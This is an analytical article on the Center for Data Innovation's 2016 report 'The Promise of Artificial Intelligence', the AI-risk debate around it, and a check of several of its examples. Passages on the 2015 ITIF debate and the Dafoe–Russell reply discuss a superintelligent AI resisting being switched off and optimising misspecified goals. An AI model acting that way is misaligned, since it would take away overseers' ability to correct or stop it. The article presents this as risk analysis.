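# The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: the Center for Data Innovation's 2016 report

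## What the report is and the warnings it answered

*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* is a policy report by Daniel Castro and Joshua New that describes 70 uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in 14 sectors of the economy and society. They wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a data policy think tank affiliated with a larger Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). The report is dated 10 October 2016, and ITIF announced it the next day. Castro and New wanted to counter "a contrary narrative" that AI raises grave concerns and should be regulated early, a view they considered "both wrong and harmful to societal progress."

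*The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* consists of a short introduction, a catalogue of examples, and a closing message to policymakers. ITIF's press release, *With Artificial Intelligence Providing Countless Benefits to Society* (2016), lists 14 sectors, from the environment to education, but counts health care twice, once for prevention and screening and once for treatment and monitoring. The report's examples include software that forecasts crop yields from space and a microscope that diagnoses malaria automatically.

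Castro and New wrote for policymakers, above all American ones. In the press release, Castro asked how they could support AI "if they do not even know what it is". The Center for Data Innovation (2016) followed up with a morning conference in Washington on 19 October. The speakers included a research leader from Google, a member of the Federal Trade Commission and a policy adviser from the White House science office. The National Science and Technology Council (2016), a White House body, also produced a report on AI. Its cover letter is dated 12 October, the same week Castro and New's report came out. ITIF's press release does not mention the council's report, so the timing may be a coincidence.

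### ITIF, the Center and their funding

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and was still its president when the report came out. ITIF is a nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan. Its mission is to promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. It openly holds that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that public policy should almost always lean towards encouraging it. ITIF also wants the state to pay for research and adopt new technology itself, so its outlook is not quite free-market. The Center applies the same outlook to data. Its stated purpose, in ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation*, is to "maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". Castro, a vice president of ITIF, directed the Center in 2016.

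ITIF received about 98 percent of its revenue from donors between March 2016 and February 2017. Its tax return for that period, *Form 990* (2017), lists $3,610,508 in contributions and grants out of $3,688,136 in total revenue. It is harder to establish which companies gave and how much, because US law does not require a charity of this type to name its donors publicly, and ITIF does not appear to have published a list of corporate supporters for 2016.

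Some information about ITIF's funding is available from before and after 2016. In February 2017 Gizmodo found from tax filings that four trade associations, representing cable, wireless, information technology and film companies, had together given ITIF about $828,000 between 2011 and 2014. Google also listed ITIF among the organisations it had supported. An ITIF spokesperson replied that no supporter provided more than a single-digit percentage of the budget and that contributors had no say in its analysis. ITIF has since named donors on its website. In mid-2026 its *Our Supporters* page listed those who had given more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX. That list doesn't show who funded ITIF in 2016. None of this shows that a donor shaped the report, and readers can check its examples without knowing who paid for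 them.

### The terms of the dispute

Most of the systems in the catalogue use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A junk mail filter built this way learns which words are suspicious from thousands of messages that people have already sorted.

Weak AI, the report's term for what other writers call "narrow AI", can do only particular kinds of task. A chess program, for example, cannot drive a car. Strong AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match or exceed human intelligence on any type of problem. It did not exist in 2016, and the warnings were mostly about it or about the "superintelligence" that might come after it and outdo people at nearly everything. Existential risk from AI is the risk that it could destroy humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its own future.

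A precautionary approach restricts a technology because it might cause harm, before anyone has shown that it does. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarizes this approach as "better to be safe than sorry" and contrasts it with an "innovation principle", which holds that most new technologies are beneficial and carry little risk. Followers of the innovation principle wait for a problem to appear and then fix it. This works for most products, but it is harder to apply to existential risks, because afterwards there might be nobody able to fix the problem.

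### What Musk, Hawking and Gates said

The warnings ITIF had in mind came from famous people, which gave them much of their force. In October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He added that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," a line ITIF quoted against him for years. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that December that AI "could spell the end of the human race." Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, then said that he was also "concerned" and agreed with Musk, Silicon UK reported.

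Of the three, Hawking gave the fullest argument. He reasoned, in words the World Science Festival later used in a film, that an AI might begin to redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. No such AI exists yet, and Hawking did not say when one might. Musk also hedged, introducing his remark with "if I were to guess", and he was not asking for the field to shut down. In the summer of 2015 he gave $7 million to researchers studying the risks of AI.

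### The debate of June 2015

ITIF first responded by holding a debate in Washington on 30 June 2015. In the invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), ITIF mentioned the year's films about murderous machines and asked whether the sky was really falling. Castro opened the event. The five speakers were Atkinson, for ITIF; Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley; Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe; Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon; and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted that Russell and Veloso both held grants from the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, and that Russell sat on its board.

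The speakers agreed on more than the title suggested. By ITIF's own account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, they all expected AI to do a great deal of good, and they broadly agreed that researchers should work on making machines behave as designed. Atkinson said that work on safety precautions should already be under way. Nobody wanted research to stop. "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" Soares said, according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* He complained that billions of dollars a year went into making machines more capable and very little into making them conform to human goals. Atkinson conceded, according to the magazine CIO, that if a risk was too high, people should turn down the benefit, however important it was.

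Atkinson and Russell disagreed about whether a machine needs intentions to be dangerous. Atkinson thought the danger was limited because nobody could yet design a robot with intentions. Russell replied that intentions were irrelevant, because a system that takes more information into account than a person, looks further ahead, and has even slightly different goals is a problem for that person even without malice. IDG News Service's *Robot apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015) also reports his argument that people do not know how to write down what humanity values, so their instructions to a machine may turn out like King Midas's wish. Switching the machine off might not work either, since a superintelligent system would have foreseen that and treated it as one of the main risks to its task.

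Atkinson also objected to the way people talked about AI. He told the panel that "apocalyptic" language would frighten policymakers and the press, cut off research funding, and so delay cures and the relief of poverty. He accused some of the speakers of advocating Luddism. (ITIF left that exchange out of its own write-up.) InsideSources reported Soares's reply that even a five percent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be "a huge frickin' deal." Soares was describing what would justify alarm rather than disputing its effect on funding, so both could be right.

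Accounts differ on who gave the estimates of when superhuman machines would arrive. ITIF wrote that the panel's estimates ranged from 5 to 150 years, but IDG News Service attributed the whole range to Soares, who offered it half in jest as a bold prediction. Veloso was the most doubtful and did not think anyone would soon combine language, planning and the other abilities in one system.

### The Luddite Award

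ITIF also used Atkinson's word from the panel in its annual Luddite Award, which went to whoever it judged had done the most to hold back innovation. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. On 21 December 2015, six months after the panel, ITIF (2015) named ten nominees and opened an online poll. The first nominees listed were "alarmists" who were "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", with Musk and Hawking as examples. Campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" were a separate entry. The other eight entries had little to do with AI; they included states that restricted automatic licence-plate readers and a paper industry that opposed electronic labels.

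The alarmists won in January 2016 with 27 percent of the vote, compared with the 10 percent each of the ten candidates would have received in an even split. The result is weak evidence of what the public thought about AI, because ITIF had a known view, ran the vote as an open internet poll, and announced the share without the number of voters. In the *Independent* article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, Bolton (2016) wrongly said that the nominations had not named Musk and Hawking directly, and tied the prize to an open letter against autonomous weapons, which was the subject of a separate nomination.

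Atkinson softened the insult in the statement that ITIF issued with the result: "Do we think either of them personally are Luddites? No, of course not." He called them pioneers of science and technology, and conceded that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including safety research. But he criticized them for encouraging a "neo-Luddite impulse" in others and said they might scare off investment.

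The award drew a sharp reply the following month. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* argues that the honest way to answer an exaggerated fear is to point out the error, and that a label smears everyone who raises a doubt. It also grants that AI spiralling out of human control is "at least a plausible hazard". The critic seems to have the stronger case here, since ITIF had hosted Russell's argument in its own debate and the award did not answer it. The essay is less fair elsewhere. It says Atkinson called Musk and Hawking Luddites, which he had expressly declined to do, and it attributes most of ITIF's funding to a "handful" of technology companies without giving figures. If ITIF's spokesperson was right that every donor supplied less than 10 percent, it would take at least six donors to supply more than half.

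### Atkinson's five myths

*“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2016), published on 6 June 2016, directly rebutted five fears about AI, answering each with a "reality".

Atkinson gave the most space to jobs. He predicted that AI would raise productivity modestly and leave the overall number of jobs unchanged. His first reason was that nearly all AI was narrow, so it would take over parts of an occupation more often than the whole. His second was a standard economic argument that when a firm cuts its costs, the savings lead to lower prices or higher wages, and people spend the extra money, which creates work elsewhere. This argument concerns total employment and is of little help to the people who lose their jobs.

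He answered the fear that AI would make people stupid by saying that some skills would fade, as horse riding had, and that what mattered was whether the machines made fewer errors than people. He wrote that they would, because "otherwise they will not be used". That assumes buyers can see the errors and care about them, and a buyer who mainly wants to save money may not. On privacy, he argued that existing law already governed what organisations could do with data, whatever software they ran. On bias, he accepted that a system could pick up prejudice from its data or its makers, but expected it to be less biased than human decision-makers in most cases. The paper's summary gives no measurements for either claim.

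The last myth was that machines would exterminate humanity. Atkinson mocked the idea, writing that people would be lucky if machines ever got clever enough to fix them a sandwich. He argued that computer chips were improving more slowly, that progress in AI outside deep learning was modest, and that a machine with human intellectual capacity was highly unlikely. But most of the field's later advances came from deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain. Atkinson also argued that even if people could build machines with human intellectual capacity, the machines would stay under human control, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe".

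Russell had contested that a year earlier, arguing that builders could believe a system safe and be mistaken, since they could not specify its goals correctly. Atkinson did not answer this argument in his summary. He compared AI to shovels and tractors, tools in the service of humans, but the comparison overlooks the same difficulty because a shovel does not pursue an objective. His recommendations were milder than his tone. He wanted governments to spend significantly more on AI research, including research to make AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent", and to deal with risks if and when they arose.

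Atkinson wanted policymakers to hear this before they made up their minds. ITIF warned in its press release, *New Report Rebuts Hyperbolic Myths About Hypothetical Harms from Artificial Intelligence* (2016), that the myths could lead policymakers to hold the technology back. In July, Atkinson (2016) went over the five myths again in the *Huffington Post*, the same week as a White House discussion on AI's social and economic effects.

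### From rebuttal to examples

Castro and New both gave Atkinson input on that paper, and he thanked them in it. Atkinson had argued that the fears were false. Their own report, four months later, accepted that and, besides some reasoning about strong AI, mainly showed what weak AI was already doing for farmers, doctors and power companies. Castro and New also had the public's unfamiliarity with AI in mind. A rebuttal is aimed at people who have heard the warnings and half believe them, while a catalogue of uses can also reach people who have no clear idea of what AI is, and Castro thought there were many of them. He said in the press release that most people were "still more likely to associate AI with Hollywood movies like The Terminator" than with software that helps the authorities fight human trafficking or speeds up the search for new drugs. Soares had made much the same complaint at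 the debate the year before, when he said he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

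## The report's argument and what it asked of policymakers

Castro and New did not set their case out in numbered steps, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AI already brings large benefits.
2. Policymakers and the public underrate those benefits.
3. The gravest fears are about strong AI, which is distant and may never arrive.
4. Precautionary regulation would delay the benefits.

They concluded that government should speed up the development and adoption of AI.

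Even if all four premises are true, they make a better case for not regulating AI than for promoting it, since a government could avoid the delay by declining to regulate. To justify promoting AI, Castro and New also needed to show that companies and public bodies would otherwise adopt it too slowly. In ITIF's press release, Castro urged policymakers to "actively spur" innovation by encouraging adoption, but he gave no evidence that adoption was lagging. The claim that people underrate AI could explain why adoption would be too slow if, for example, hospital managers were passing over useful tools because they had never heard of them.

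### What the public thought

Castro and New cite no survey to show that people underrate AI's benefits, and Castro's remark about *The Terminator* was only an impression, though he may have been right about the mood. In a YouGov poll for the British Science Association in early 2016, 36 percent of British adults said AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. That June, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for its views on AI and received 161 responses, according to *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One citizen began with "Haven't any of you seen Terminator?", according to the collected answers to the office's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

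But people can fear AI without underrating it. Another response came from a "Concerned Truck Driver", who was worried that the technology would work and warned that AI research would automate one of the most common jobs in the country. People who answer a government notice are not a representative sample of the public, and even a proper poll could not show that people underrate AI without some measure of its real worth to compare their answers with.

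More recent polls show plenty of worry about AI. Pew Research Center, in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), found that 57 percent of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25 percent rated its benefits as high. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, covered the separate issue of pace. Someone who thinks highly of AI for cancer screening can still want it to slow down so that schools and employers have time to adjust, and a list of benefits need not change that person's mind.

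The trend is also some evidence against the idea that worry comes from unfamiliarity. More than a billion people now use AI, and Americans grew more concerned as it spread. The evidence is not conclusive, because the people who use AI most may not be the ones who worry about it.

### Weak AI, strong AI and the forecasts

Castro and New answered the fear of a machine takeover by separating weak AI from strong AI. Their example of weak AI was Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which cannot drive a car or read medical records. They also wrote that human-level AI might be as far away as it had been decades earlier. Their source for this claim, the most disputed in the report, was a rebuttal their colleague Atkinson had published four months before.

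Atkinson had in turn quoted Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, who thought people "generalize from performance to competence". Software that can caption a photograph of a wedding may not be able to explain what a wedding is, as a person who wrote the same caption could.

There was better support for the claim. A month before Castro and New's report, a panel of seventeen specialists published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. They found no "general purpose" AI and thought a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Brooks sat on this panel too, so it was not wholly independent of Atkinson's paper. The National Science and Technology Council agreed that general AI was at least decades away. It recalled that the AI pioneer Herb Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess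 within ten years; it took forty. But it also reported that expert estimates for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away.

Ten years later the line between weak and strong AI is much harder to draw. A single general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems and summarise a medical record, though driving is still done by purpose-built systems. Such a model fits neither of Castro and New's categories. It is not weak AI in the report's sense, because its makers did not build it for particular kinds of task, and it is not strong AI as long as people still do better on some problems.

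Forecasts have changed as well. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than half, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Both have spent their careers trying to build AGI, so they may lean towards early dates.

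The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The experts still disagree by more than a decade, but "as far off as ever" no longer describes what they expect.

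In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) sorts objections to AI risk into six groups, the first being that superintelligence is too far off to worry about. He replies that methods for making superintelligence safe may take even longer to develop, and that it might arrive early. Yampolskiy is a partisan in this argument and likens the sceptics to people who deny climate change. The insults he collects include "fear of technology, opportunism, or ignorance", Atkinson's description of AI's critics. Still, he grants that doubt about future systems is more reasonable than doubt about existing ones, because nobody can test a machine that does not exist.

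### Harm from weak AI

Weak AI can discriminate, intrude on people's privacy and take their jobs, so hearing that strong AI is far away doesn't reassure people who worry about these things. Atkinson had at least addressed all three in his list of myths.

In its response to OSTP, Microsoft mentioned two cases of possible discrimination, both involving software built for narrow tasks. A professor at Carnegie Mellon had found that women saw search advertisements for highly paid jobs less often than men did. A journalist had concluded that a commercial program, which many state courts used to predict who would reoffend, was biased against black defendants.

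Critics of the court program had objected that it overestimated the risk of reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. Sebastian Benthall, of the School of Information at Berkeley, disputed this charge in his own response. He argued that if reoffending rates really differ between two groups, an accurate predictor will score them differently whenever its data correlate with race. He blamed the courts for punishing people because of a high score, and attributed some of the difference in rates to unequal policing. Even if the fault lies in how the software is used, the defendant is no better off, and someone in government still has to decide whether courts may use it.

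The One Hundred Year Study panel was as doubtful as Castro and New about superhuman machines, but it took nearer problems seriously, including surveillance in cities full of sensors and speech recognition that works badly for women and people with accents. Like Atkinson, it held that AI could make lending and sentencing less biased than they are when people decide alone. On jobs, the National Science and Technology Council reported an analysis by the president's economic advisers, who expected automation to hit low-wage work hardest and saw a risk that it would widen the pay gap between more and less educated workers.

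### The cost of delay

ITIF argued against early regulation because delaying AI would deprive people of its benefits. Atkinson called the harm from developing AI more slowly "enormous", and listed lower income growth and slower progress in health care and the environment. The National Science and Technology Council thought that smart vehicles might save hundreds of thousands of lives a year worldwide. If that is right, a rule that delayed them by a year without making them safer would lead to that many deaths, and nobody could identify the victims. Officials seldom hear about deaths like these, but they do hear about people killed by new machines, so ITIF had a good reason to press the point.

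The argument compares two losses. If AI brings benefits worth *B* a year, a restriction that delays them by *t* years loses roughly *B* × *t*. If the restriction also lowers the probability of some harm *H* by *p*, it prevents an expected loss of *p* × *H*, and it is justified when *p* × *H* exceeds *B* × *t*. Castro and New gave 70 examples of such benefits. They did not estimate *t* for any actual rule, and by treating strong AI as remote they in effect set *p* close to zero for the worst case. That assumption matters little for an ordinary faulty product, but the end of human control is so large a harm that even a small *p* could justify years of delay. Soares made this point at the 2015 debate, using the example of a five percent chance.

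Regulation can also allow a technology in stages, without banning it or waiting for something to go wrong. The National Science and Technology Council described the Department of Transportation's work on test beds for self-driving cars and drones, and on rules that would permit more uses as evidence of safe operation grew. The Council wanted officials to ask first whether existing rules already covered a risk, and to lower the cost of compliance where this wouldn't make products less safe.

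The One Hundred Year Study adds that officials who know little about AI may refuse a promising system, or take the industry's word and approve one that nobody has checked properly. The panel did share ITIF's worry about public fear of AI. It thought that a society that met AI mainly with suspicion would slow its development or drive it underground, and that this would hinder work on safety.

Some of the people most worried about strong AI did not ask for heavy regulation. Writing to OSTP for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", partly because AI research could save so many lives, and asked for technical research on safety and control. The Future of Life Institute asked for at least 5 percent of AI funding to go towards making systems robust, understandable and safe.

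The Future of Life Institute also wanted an international agreement to prevent the development of fully autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch called for a pre-emptive ban on them. Such a ban would have been precautionary, because those weapons did not yet exist, but it would not have delayed civilian uses of AI such as crop forecasting and microscopes that detect malaria.

### Dafoe and Russell against Etzioni

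About three weeks after Castro and New's report, Russell returned to the argument he had made at ITIF's debate. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, were replying to an article by Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who was on the Stanford panel. Etzioni's article was headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and its main target was *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

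Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the danger comes from "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". An optimiser looks for the actions that score best on the goal its designers gave it. If the designers left out something that people care about, those actions may sacrifice it. For example, a system told only to shorten hospital waiting lists could do so by striking patients off them. With a simple program, someone notices the problem and corrects the goal, but Dafoe and Russell feared that the results of a more intelligent program might be unpredictable and impossible to reverse.

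This argument does not depend on when superintelligence arrives. Etzioni had asked AI researchers for a date, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that they did not see a threat. Russell had given that answer himself and was nonetheless worried. Bostrom had asked the hundred most-cited researchers in the field directly about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Etzioni's survey was therefore poor evidence for his headline. Calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" also looks less reasonable now, since 25 years from 2016 is 2041, a year after Erdil's median estimate for full automation.

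Etzioni had also complained that pessimists overlook AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing engineers who study nuclear meltdowns of forgetting cheap electricity. The same reply works against Castro and New, because 70 good uses of weak AI are no evidence that people could control a far more capable system.

Dafoe and Russell's historical argument was less convincing. They recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts can be too pessimistic about a technology, but they can also be too optimistic, as Simon was about chess.

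Etzioni replied on 2 November and apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said all three agreed that personal attacks should be avoided, that the risk should be judged by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, a concern the White House report had partly allayed. He wrote that "time will tell" on their remaining differences. He did not address the point about objectives.

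### What Castro and New recommended

The Promise of Artificial Intelligence closes by asking policymakers to weigh AI's benefits, respond to "legitimate concerns", keep "alarmists" from causing delay, and encourage adoption. This closing message does not propose a budget or a bill, or give any agency a task.

Castro and New did not define "legitimate", so people on opposite sides of a policy dispute could both cite the report. If a city wanted to suspend its police department's facial recognition software until someone had tested it on people of different races, a supporter could call the concern legitimate and the vendor could call it alarmist. A criterion would have helped, such as whether there is evidence of harm from a system already in use, or whether existing law covers the problem.

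A general message can be useful. Castro thought many policymakers did not know what AI was, and they may need a reason to care about it before they need a draft law. But the report did not tell officials who agreed with it what to do next.

Other reports that year made more specific recommendations. The One Hundred Year Study made three: build up technical expertise at all levels of government, remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI, and spend more on studying those effects. It named two statutes as obstacles, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which left researchers unsure whether they could lawfully take a company's system apart to examine it. The National Science and Technology Council published a separate plan for federal research alongside its report, called for the government to monitor AI progress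 abroad, and promised a further study of automation and jobs.

Industry also made specific requests. In its response to OSTP, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked for more visas for skilled foreign workers, more public data sets and more technologists inside agencies. It also argued that the state should pay for research because private firms invest too little when the returns are uncertain. Microsoft wanted research into best practices for safety-critical AI, and suggested phased trials, like those for new medicines, and disclosure of failure rates. Castro and New could have included proposals from either response and still been optimistic about AI.

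OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the Center a chance to propose specific measures that summer. It allowed up to 2,000 words, set a deadline of 22 July, and included among its topics the steps the federal government could take to encourage research across disciplines. The Center filed comments that July (ITIF, *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, 2016). New (2016), in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, described the filing as an outline of AI's main benefits and challenges that would help policymakers support AI and avoid "unfounded alarmist narratives". That description includes no particular measure. Atkinson's June paper had gone a little further by asking for more research money. By 2025 the Center was more specific, and its *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025)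 called for agencies to draw up AI adoption strategies for each sector.

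## The 70 examples as evidence of benefit

The 70 examples fill most of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* and make up most of its argument. They fall into 14 categories of five examples each. Castro and New also sort what AI does into seven functions: monitoring, discovering, predicting, interpreting, and interacting with the physical environment, with people and with machines.

LettuceBot, a weeding machine made by the Californian company Blue River Technology, illustrates how the labels apply. A tractor pulls it along a row of seedlings while cameras photograph the ground. Software classifies each plant as lettuce or a weed, which is interpreting. A nozzle then sprays only the unwanted plants, which is interacting with the physical environment. A farmer thinking of buying one would also want to know how much herbicide it saves and what it costs, which none of the seven functions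 covers.

Castro and New give no rule for choosing their examples. They rely mostly on press articles and company announcements, and they include no failures. By a rough count, 14 of the 70 examples involve IBM, Google or Microsoft, which did a lot of the AI work of the time. Companies announce their successes more readily than their disappointments. A policymaker therefore can't use the catalogue to estimate how often AI projects work.

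### Plans, prototypes and results

In its press release, ITIF (2016) described all 70 examples as "already generating social and economic benefits around the globe". That was true of some, but others were plans or working prototypes, and for others someone had measured the software's accuracy but not whether it helped anyone.

In 2016, DeepMind had yet to train its planned radiotherapy software, so no patient could have benefited from it. The company wanted the software to mark out tumours and healthy tissue on scans of head and neck cancers so that doctors could prepare treatment faster. Two years later, DeepMind and its hospital partners reported close to expert performance, so the plan was sensible, but they had tested the software on scans and had not measured how patients fared.

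The example of the public schools in Tacoma, Washington, comes closer to showing a measured benefit. The schools used software to predict which pupils might drop out, and their graduation rate, the outcome that matters here, rose from 55 to 78 percent. But there was no comparison group, and a district worried enough about dropouts to buy prediction software is probably trying other remedies too. Graduation rates in similar districts without the software would give some idea of how much of the rise it caused.

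### What 70 percent accuracy means

The Norwegian phone company Telenor built a model that predicts from phone records whether a customer is illiterate, with 70 percent accuracy. How good that is depends on the share of customers who are illiterate.

The table gives results per 1,000 people. The first two columns use invented populations and an invented model that correctly classifies 70 percent of literate people and 70 percent of illiterate people. The last column uses figures from Sundsøy's *Can mobile usage predict illiteracy in a developing country?* (2016), the study behind the example.

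| | Invented: 50% illiterate | Invented: 5% illiterate | Telenor: 6.8% illiterate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate people flagged | 350 | 35 | 49 |
| Literate people flagged by mistake | 150 | 285 | 280 |
| Share of flagged people who are illiterate | 70% | 11% | 15% |
| Accuracy of answering "literate" every time | 50% | 95% | 93% |

About 85 of every 100 customers whom Telenor's model flagged as illiterate could read. A program that called everybody literate would have been 93 percent accurate, but it would have found no one who needed help.

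Sundsøy wrote that the model did 10 times better than random guessing. He seems to have divided its 70 percent accuracy by the 6.8 percent base rate, but those figures measure different things. If a charity picked customers at random, 6.8 in every 100 would be illiterate. If it picked from the model's list, about 15 would be. That is roughly twice as good, which could still be worth having if the charity only wanted to decide where to hand out leaflets about evening classes. (The leaflets would need pictures.)

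Sundsøy was more interested in mapping illiteracy by neighbourhood in countries whose household surveys are old or missing. But a customer's usual longitude and latitude were among the strongest predictors. The model had partly learned where illiterate people lived from a survey of 76,000 people, which it could not do in a country without such a survey. He left testing the model in other countries to future work.

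### The psychosis predictor

The catalogue also includes software that predicted psychosis from speech with "100 percent" accuracy. The figure comes from *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* (2015), for which Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues interviewed 34 people aged 14 to 27 who already had mild psychotic symptoms. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers then followed the participants for up to two and a half years, during which five became psychotic.

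The software measured three things in each transcript: the sharpest jump in meaning between one phrase and the next, the length of the longest phrase, and how often the speaker used words such as "which" and "that". Together, these measurements gave each person a point in three-dimensional space. Bedi and colleagues drew the smallest solid without dents, called a convex hull, around the points for the 29 people who had not become psychotic. The points for the five who had all lay outside it.

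The researchers described testing the method by leaving out one person at a time, redrawing the hull without that person, and checking whether the missing point fell inside. This test cannot produce a perfect score unless two people have identical measurements, because each corner of the hull is a person. Removing that person shrinks the hull, so their point falls outside and the software wrongly predicts psychosis. A solid has at least four corners, so the software should have got at least four of the 29 wrong, for an accuracy of at most 30 out of 34, or 88 percent. The reported 100 percent seems to measure how well the hull fitted the people whose data were used to draw it.

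Bedi and colleagues warned that their estimate might be too high, because the sample was too small to set aside a group for testing. They also reported that the software beat predictions from clinical ratings, which were 79 percent accurate. Predicting that nobody would become psychotic would have been 85 percent accurate, although the clinical ratings identified two of the five people who did.

Later work has been less impressive. *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth* (Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues, 2018), by a team that overlapped with the first, describes a new model built from the speech of 59 young people in Los Angeles, 19 of whom became psychotic. The model was 83 percent accurate for that group, compared with 68 percent for always predicting no psychosis. For the original 34 people in New York, it was 79 percent accurate, below the 85 percent for always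 predicting no psychosis. This was a fairer test than the one in 2015 because the model had not learned from the New York group, but the model was a different one and used partly different measurements.

Ten years after the first study, *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures* (Tan, Lieu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 45-second recordings of 41 people at risk in Singapore. Those who became psychotic spoke more slowly and haltingly than those who recovered, but the coherence of their speech did not differ significantly. The best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two groups it had to tell apart, was 85 percent, with a margin of error from 51 to 94 percent. The bottom of that range is barely better than chance. A 45-second recording may contain too little speech to show what an hour's interview can.

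*Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies, only three of which specifically examined how well such software predicts psychosis. Those three included the 2015 study and its follow-up. The reviewers are optimistic about the method but urge caution because the studies differ so much in design and size. Speech analysis may well turn out to be useful for predicting psychosis, but in 2016 it was still much too early to count it as a benefit.

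### Google's data centre

The report credits AI with cutting a Google data centre's energy use by 15 percent. In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) claimed a much smaller saving. Their system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent, which reduced "overhead", the energy a data centre uses on everything except computing, by 15 percent.

They measured this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. They did not give the site's PUE. If it was 1.12, about the average Google reported for its data centres then, the building would use 112 units of energy for every 100 that went to the computers, an overhead of 12. Cutting that overhead by 15 percent would save 1.8 units, or about 1.6 percent of the total. Saving 15 percent of the total would take 16.8 units, which is more than the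 whole overhead, so at that PUE even turning the cooling off completely would not save that much.

DNV's *DeepMind AI Proves Efficient in Managing Data Center Power* also turned the figure into a 15 percent overall saving, as Castro and New did. Castro and New's notes for this example cite an article from February 2015, well over a year before Evans and Gao announced the result, so a reader who checked the cited article would not have found the mistake.

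Even without the larger number, the real saving was worthwhile, and this is one of the better examples in the catalogue. DNV put Google's 2014 electricity use at about 4.4 million megawatt-hours, and 1.6 percent of that is roughly 70,000 megawatt-hours. DeepMind later let the software control the cooling directly and reported average energy savings of around 30 percent within months.

### What became of the transport examples

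Someone who checks only some of the report's 70 examples can pick just the failures or just the successes. Checking all five examples in one category avoids this selection, and transport is a good choice because its projects had to work on real roads and rails.

The WEpods were two small driverless buses that ran between Ede-Wageningen station and a university campus in the Dutch province of Gelderland. After the first results, masstransit.network reported that such services could run commercially within a few years, in less busy areas and at certain times. According to DutchNews.nl's *Driverless cars move from Gelderland to Germany after Dutch trial is halted* (2019), the project stopped at the end of 2017. The province, which had put in €4.1 million, rejected the word "failure" because its aim had been to learn. That is a fair defence of an experiment, but the buses took longer than a bicycle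 to cover the 6.5 kilometres.

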